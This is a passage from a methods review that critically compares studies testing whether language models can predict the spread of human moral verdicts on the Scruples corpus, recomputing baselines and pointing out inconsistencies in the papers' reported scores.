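| Anecdotes, two classes | Zephyr-7B | 0.697 | 0.650 | 12.94 | 8.94 |
| Anecdotes, two classes | Mistral-7B | 0.670 | 0.665 | 12.50 | 8.54 |
| Anecdotes, two classes | Llama, 8B | 0.853 | 0.601 | 10.89 | 8.23 |

GPT-4o, which they did not tune, had a cross-entropy of 0.669 on the Dilemmas.

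Predicting an even split on every Dilemma scores 0.693, so before tuning, all three open models did worse than a forecast that ignores the text. Zephyr and Mistral still did worse after tuning. The table below compares these scores with those of the 2020 models. It also shows each model's improvement over an even split, as a share of the distance from an even split to BEST.

| Forecast on the Dilemmas | Cross-entropy | Share of the distance covered |
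|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 0.700 | −3% |
| Zephyr-7B, tuned | 0.699 | −3% |
| Even split | 0.693 | 0% |
| Llama, 8B, tuned | 0.684 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.669 | 12% |
| BERT, majority labels | 0.606 | 45% |
| RoBERTa, majority labels | 0.577 | 60% |
| RoBERTa, Dirichlet-multinomial | 0.566 | 65% |
| BEST | 0.498 | 100% |

Two models stayed above 0.693 after training on the corpus, which is surprising because a model only has to learn to answer 50/50 to reach that score. Senthilkumar and colleagues suggest overfitting or a need for further optimization. Their training method, which they describe as text-to-text, may also explain the scores, because learning to write the right output doesn't necessarily make a model's yes/no probabilities match the vote shares.

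GPT-4o may have been much better at picking the less ethical action than its score suggests. Senthilkumar and colleagues say that it put about 90% on one answer regardless of the scenario. A 90/10 forecast has a penalty of 0.105 for each vote that agrees with it and 2.303 for each vote that doesn't. GPT-4o's average penalty of 0.669 would mean that about 74% of votes agreed with it. If it had put 74% on the same answers, it would have scored about 0.57, about the same as RoBERTa.

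That agreement rate is suspiciously high, because under a uniform prior even the oracle's choice would match only 75% of votes. GPT-4o's confidence probably varied more than the description implies. Still, the calculation shows how much could depend on temperature scaling, which Lourie and colleagues applied to their models but Senthilkumar and colleagues don't mention.

### What survives of the 2024 results

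The Anecdotes scores are for two classes, so they are not directly comparable with the much higher five-class scores of 1.03 to 1.09 for BERT and RoBERTa. Merging classes can only lower a forecast's cross-entropy. A fair comparison would add up RoBERTa's five predicted shares into the same two classes and rescore them.

A constant forecast is a more useful baseline. In the development set, 35% of the votes other than INFO blamed the author, and always forecasting 35% would score about 0.65 averaged over votes. The average share of blame per Anecdote may well be lower, because popular posts tend to attract more blame. If it were 30%, always forecasting 30% would score 0.61. Only the tuned Llama, at 0.601, beats both scores, and it barely beats the second. Senthilkumar and colleagues also describe calculating the vote shares and then binarizing them by majority, so it's unclear whether the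 targets were shares or majority labels.

The paper's text and tables disagree in several places:

- The text gives the tuned Mistral a cross-entropy of 0.6699 on the Dilemmas, while the table gives 0.6999. The table also prints a reduction of 1.26%, which fits only 0.6999.
- The text on the tuned Anecdotes models repeats the Dilemmas scores, such as 0.6837 for Llama. It calls the cross-entropies relatively stable, although Llama's fell from 0.853 to 0.601 in the table.
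- The text refers to Llama 3.1 and the tables to Llama 3, which are different releases.
- The formula printed for the soft cross-entropy is the one for BEST, which doesn't depend on any model's predictions. The scores differ between models, so the actual calculation must have been something else.

The first of these affects the abstract's claim that the tuned Mistral was on par with GPT-4o. That is true on the Dilemmas if Mistral scored 0.6699, but if it scored 0.6999, it did worse than predicting an even split.

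Senthilkumar and colleagues also conclude that models were "less confident" but better calibrated on the Dilemmas, and more confident but often miscalibrated on the Anecdotes. Their results don't support the claims about confidence or calibration. Cross-entropy doesn't measure confidence, and a forecast near 50/50 can't score far above 0.693, so Llama's 0.853 is a sign of too much confidence in the wrong answers. The claim about calibration relies on Dirichlet losses that aren't comparable, because the datasets have different numbers of votes.

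The raw yes/no probabilities of three small models predicted crowd workers' votes poorly. Tuning lowered every cross-entropy in the tables, although Mistral's gains of 0.009 and 0.004 are too small to mean much. None of the models matched BERT or RoBERTa on the Dilemmas, at least without temperature scaling. The results don't show that language models in general can't predict these votes, because the prompts asked for the model's own answer, not an estimate of how people had voted.

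### Neutral answers and decisive judges

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, studied whether models stay neutral on questions that divide people. Their benchmark draws on ten datasets and includes 100 Anecdotes. They tested five models in four settings:

- As an answerer, the model read the post and replied "wrong", "not wrong" or "debatable".
- As a pairwise judge, it compared two short answers, one defending each side, and picked the better one or declared a tie.
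- As a pointwise judge, it scored the two answers separately, and equal scores counted as neutral.
- In a debate, two copies of the model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

The table gives the percentage of neutral results on the Anecdotes.

| Model | Answerer | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.0 | 26.3 | 85.7 | 3.5 |
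| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 10.7 | 37.7 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 0.7 | 32.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5 | 0.7 | 32.3 | 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.0 | 26.7 | 40.3 | 25.5 |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that models are fairly neutral when they answer but take sides when they judge or debate. All five models fit this pattern in pairwise judging, but Claude and the larger Llama were more neutral in pointwise judging than when answering, and the smaller Llama was more neutral in debates than when answering.

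How often the answerers are neutral also depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o gave neutral answers 73% of the time when "debatable" was an explicit option, but only 21% of the time when it could reply freely. Compared with that 21%, GPT-4o was more neutral as a pointwise judge (37.7%) and about equally neutral in debates. Offering the option could therefore explain much of the reported contrast.

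A judge's tie means something different from an answerer's "debatable", because the judges rated the quality of written answers. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that judges often declared ties when both sides were well argued. They also had GPT-4o judge bare replies such as "yes" and "no", and it declared ties on almost 99% of the Anecdotes in the pairwise setting. GPT-4o gave these replies low scores because they were so short, so the ties are weak evidence of whether it considered the author's conduct debatable.

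It is unclear how divisive the 100 Anecdotes were. Radharapu and colleagues kept posts with at least ten votes and drew 100 at random. They say that they "preserve the dataset's default setting of 50/50 agreement", but Scruples has no such setting. For several other datasets, they removed questions on which more than 70% of people agreed, but they don't mention doing this for Scruples. Without that filter, the sample could include posts like the one about the parked car, where 14 of 15 voters chose OTHER and a model would be right to take a side.

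The study compared the judges with human votes using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. Averaged over moral, causal and linguistic questions, more decisive judges were further from the human answers. This is almost inevitable when most questions have near-even votes. A tie counts as half a vote for each side, so a judge that always declares a tie matches an even split without reading anything. The comparison is also coarse, because three rounds of judging allow only seven possible vote shares.

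### Five-class accuracy and what it hides

*ProMoral-Bench* tested ten prompting strategies on newer models, with one answer per post at temperature 0. Each model chose among the five Anecdote verdicts, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the dataset's label. The table gives each model's accuracy with a plain instruction and with its best prompt. Weighted F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by how common each class is.

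| Model | Accuracy, plain instruction | Best prompt | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.546 | examples with brief reasoning | 0.656 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.348 | examples with brief reasoning | 0.600 | 0.638 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.503 | role of an ethics professor | 0.596 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.493 | reasoning from basic facts | 0.590 | 0.611 |

With each model's three best prompts, accuracy ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. The choice of prompt often affected accuracy more than the choice of model. Gemini gained 25 percentage points from a better prompt, while the four models' best results differed by less than seven points. The number of posts ranged from 50 to 1,466, depending on the model and prompt. Claude's best result came from 450 posts, so its margin of error is about four points.

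OTHER is probably the majority label on roughly 69% of the development Anecdotes. If the test sample had a similar mix, always answering OTHER would have been more accurate than every model with every prompt. But that constant answer would have a weighted F1 of only about 0.57, below the best result of each of the four models, so the models had evidently picked up something about the less common verdicts. Their weighted F1 was also consistently higher than their accuracy, which suggests that they often chose a rarer verdict on posts labeled OTHER.

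Accuracy against majority labels also doesn't show whether a model's errors fall on posts where voters agreed or on posts where they were divided. Suppose voters were unanimous on 50 posts and split 60/40 on another 50, and two models each match 60 of the 100 majority labels, for an accuracy of 0.60. The first model makes all its mistakes on the divided posts, so on average 72% of voters agree with it. The second makes all its mistakes on the unanimous posts, so on average only 40% of voters agree with it. A model also gets no credit for recognizing that voters were split on a post.

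The models also stated their confidence, but a single number doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the four other verdicts. For its calibration analysis, *ProMoral-Bench* groups AUTHOR, OTHER and EVERYBODY as "fault", which puts opposite verdicts about the author in the same class.

The published calibration scores are also inconsistent with each other. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and the Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts. For the same forecasts and outcomes, the Brier score can't be lower than the square of the calibration error. GPT-4.1's calibration error with the plain instruction is 0.396, so its Brier score should be at least 0.157, but the reported value is 0.054. The two scores must therefore measure different things, and a user would need to check the released code before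 relying on either.

### Newer posts with the spread of votes kept

Russo and colleagues compared models with the spread of human verdicts, using a new collection from the same forum rather than Scruples. After rewriting and filtering posts from July to December 2024, they had 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 each. They kept only YTA and NTA votes, so the human result for each dilemma is the share of voters who found the poster's conduct acceptable.

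Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The score is the absolute difference between the human and model shares, which equals the total variation distance when there are two classes. At a temperature of 1, the average difference was 0.23 to 0.25 for three OpenAI models (o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini), 0.29 to 0.33 for three Claude models and 0.31 to 0.34 for the other four. Pooling the models' answers reduced the average difference to 0.22.

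A forecaster could get about the same averages without reading the text. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five levels of consensus between 50% and 100%, so the majority's average share is about 75%. Always forecasting 50/50 would miss by about 0.25 on average, and so would always forecasting 100% for the majority's side.

Unlike the even-split forecast, the models came close to the human shares when nearly everyone agreed, and the gap grew as people became more divided. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models missed by about 0.34, while always forecasting 50/50 would have missed by about 0.05. Russo and colleagues say that even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

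A model that repeats itself should produce this pattern. If it always gives the same verdict, its gap equals the share of people who disagree with it, which is small on clear cases and about half on divided ones. Chance also adds a little to the gap. Two sets of 32 verdicts from the same evenly divided population would differ by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.04 if the population were split 95/5, which is far too small an effect to explain the rise to 0.34.

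Giving the models personas didn't help much. Russo and colleagues tried one version with ages and genders sampled from users who had disclosed theirs, and another with age, gender and political leaning inferred from commenters' activity elsewhere on Reddit. The gaps were 0.29 and 0.27 respectively, no better than those of the GPT models without personas.

A prompt based on moral values did much better. Russo and colleagues used an automatic classifier and found that ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the value mentions in the models' explanations, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common values in people's explanations. They therefore gave the model a different set of values for each sample, drawn from those that people mention on the same topic. This reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas.

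The last figure, a gap of 0.05, seems too good. With 32 samples per dilemma, even a model that leaned exactly 50/50 would miss the human shares in that group by about 0.09 on average. The smaller gap is plausible only if those dilemmas had many more votes than average or the samples varied less than independent ones would. The value profiles also came from comments in the same dataset, and Russo and colleagues don't mention setting any dilemmas aside for testing. The method is worth testing on new posts, but it can't be applied directly to Scruples, whose records contain vote totals but no comments.

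### How the designs compare

The four studies measure different things, so their results can't be placed on one scale.

| Study | Items | Human target | Model's answer | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senthilkumar and colleagues | both parts of Scruples | votes on two options; target unclear for Anecdotes | yes/no token probabilities | cross-entropy |
| Radharapu and colleagues | 100 Anecdotes | none for the neutrality results | a verdict, a rating or a debate result | percentage neutral |
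| *ProMoral-Bench* | 50 to 1,466 Anecdotes | one of five labels | one answer at temperature 0 | accuracy and F1 |
| Russo and colleagues | 1,618 rewritten posts from 2024 | vote shares in two classes | repeated answers at temperature 1 | difference in shares |

The last two studies are the most useful to compare when planning a new one. *ProMoral-Bench* could not have detected what Russo and colleagues found, because scoring one answer against one label doesn't measure disagreement among people or among a model's answers. Russo and colleagues' design leaves out EVERYBODY, NOBODY and INFO, so it can't show whether models recognize a dispute in which both people, or neither, did wrong.

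The models Russo and colleagues tested would probably also do worst on the most divided Anecdotes, since Anecdotes come from the same forum and pose the same kind of question. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Repeating the design on Scruples would need some care because a typical Anecdote has only eight votes. Two sets of eight verdicts from an evenly divided population differ by about 0.20 on average, so much of the measured gap would be noise. Cross-entropy compared with BEST would work better.

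Senthilkumar and colleagues used token probabilities, and Russo and colleagues used repeated sampling. Both methods tend to do worse than asking a model to state the vote shares, so neither result shows how well a model could forecast the votes that way.

### Other uses in 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies use Scruples to test groups of models. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines what happens when several language-model agents deliberate together. One of its tests uses 100 Scruples items on which people agreed, each with more than 45 participants and a "stance cross-entropy" below 0.05.

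If that measure is the entropy of a two-sided vote in nats, the threshold is very strict. One dissenter among 46 voters gives an entropy of 0.105, and a post with one dissenting vote would pass only if it had about 115 voters or more. Such posts are suitable for testing whether deliberation leads agents away from a clear answer, but not for testing how well agents reproduce human disagreement, because the voters almost all agreed.

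The same study uses a Brier score to compare the share of agents that answer "yes" with the answer the underlying model gives when asked alone. This score measures how far the group follows the model's initial tendency. Readers could easily mistake it for a score against human votes.

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) uses the corpus for debates between models with assigned personas, to study how the personas affect moral decisions and persuasion rather than how well a model predicts votes. It warns that models that learn from or debate Reddit users' judgments may underrepresent people in the Global South, minority cultures and people who don't speak English. Giving a model a persona from one of these groups doesn't solve the problem, because Scruples has no separate vote counts for those groups to check the model's answers against.
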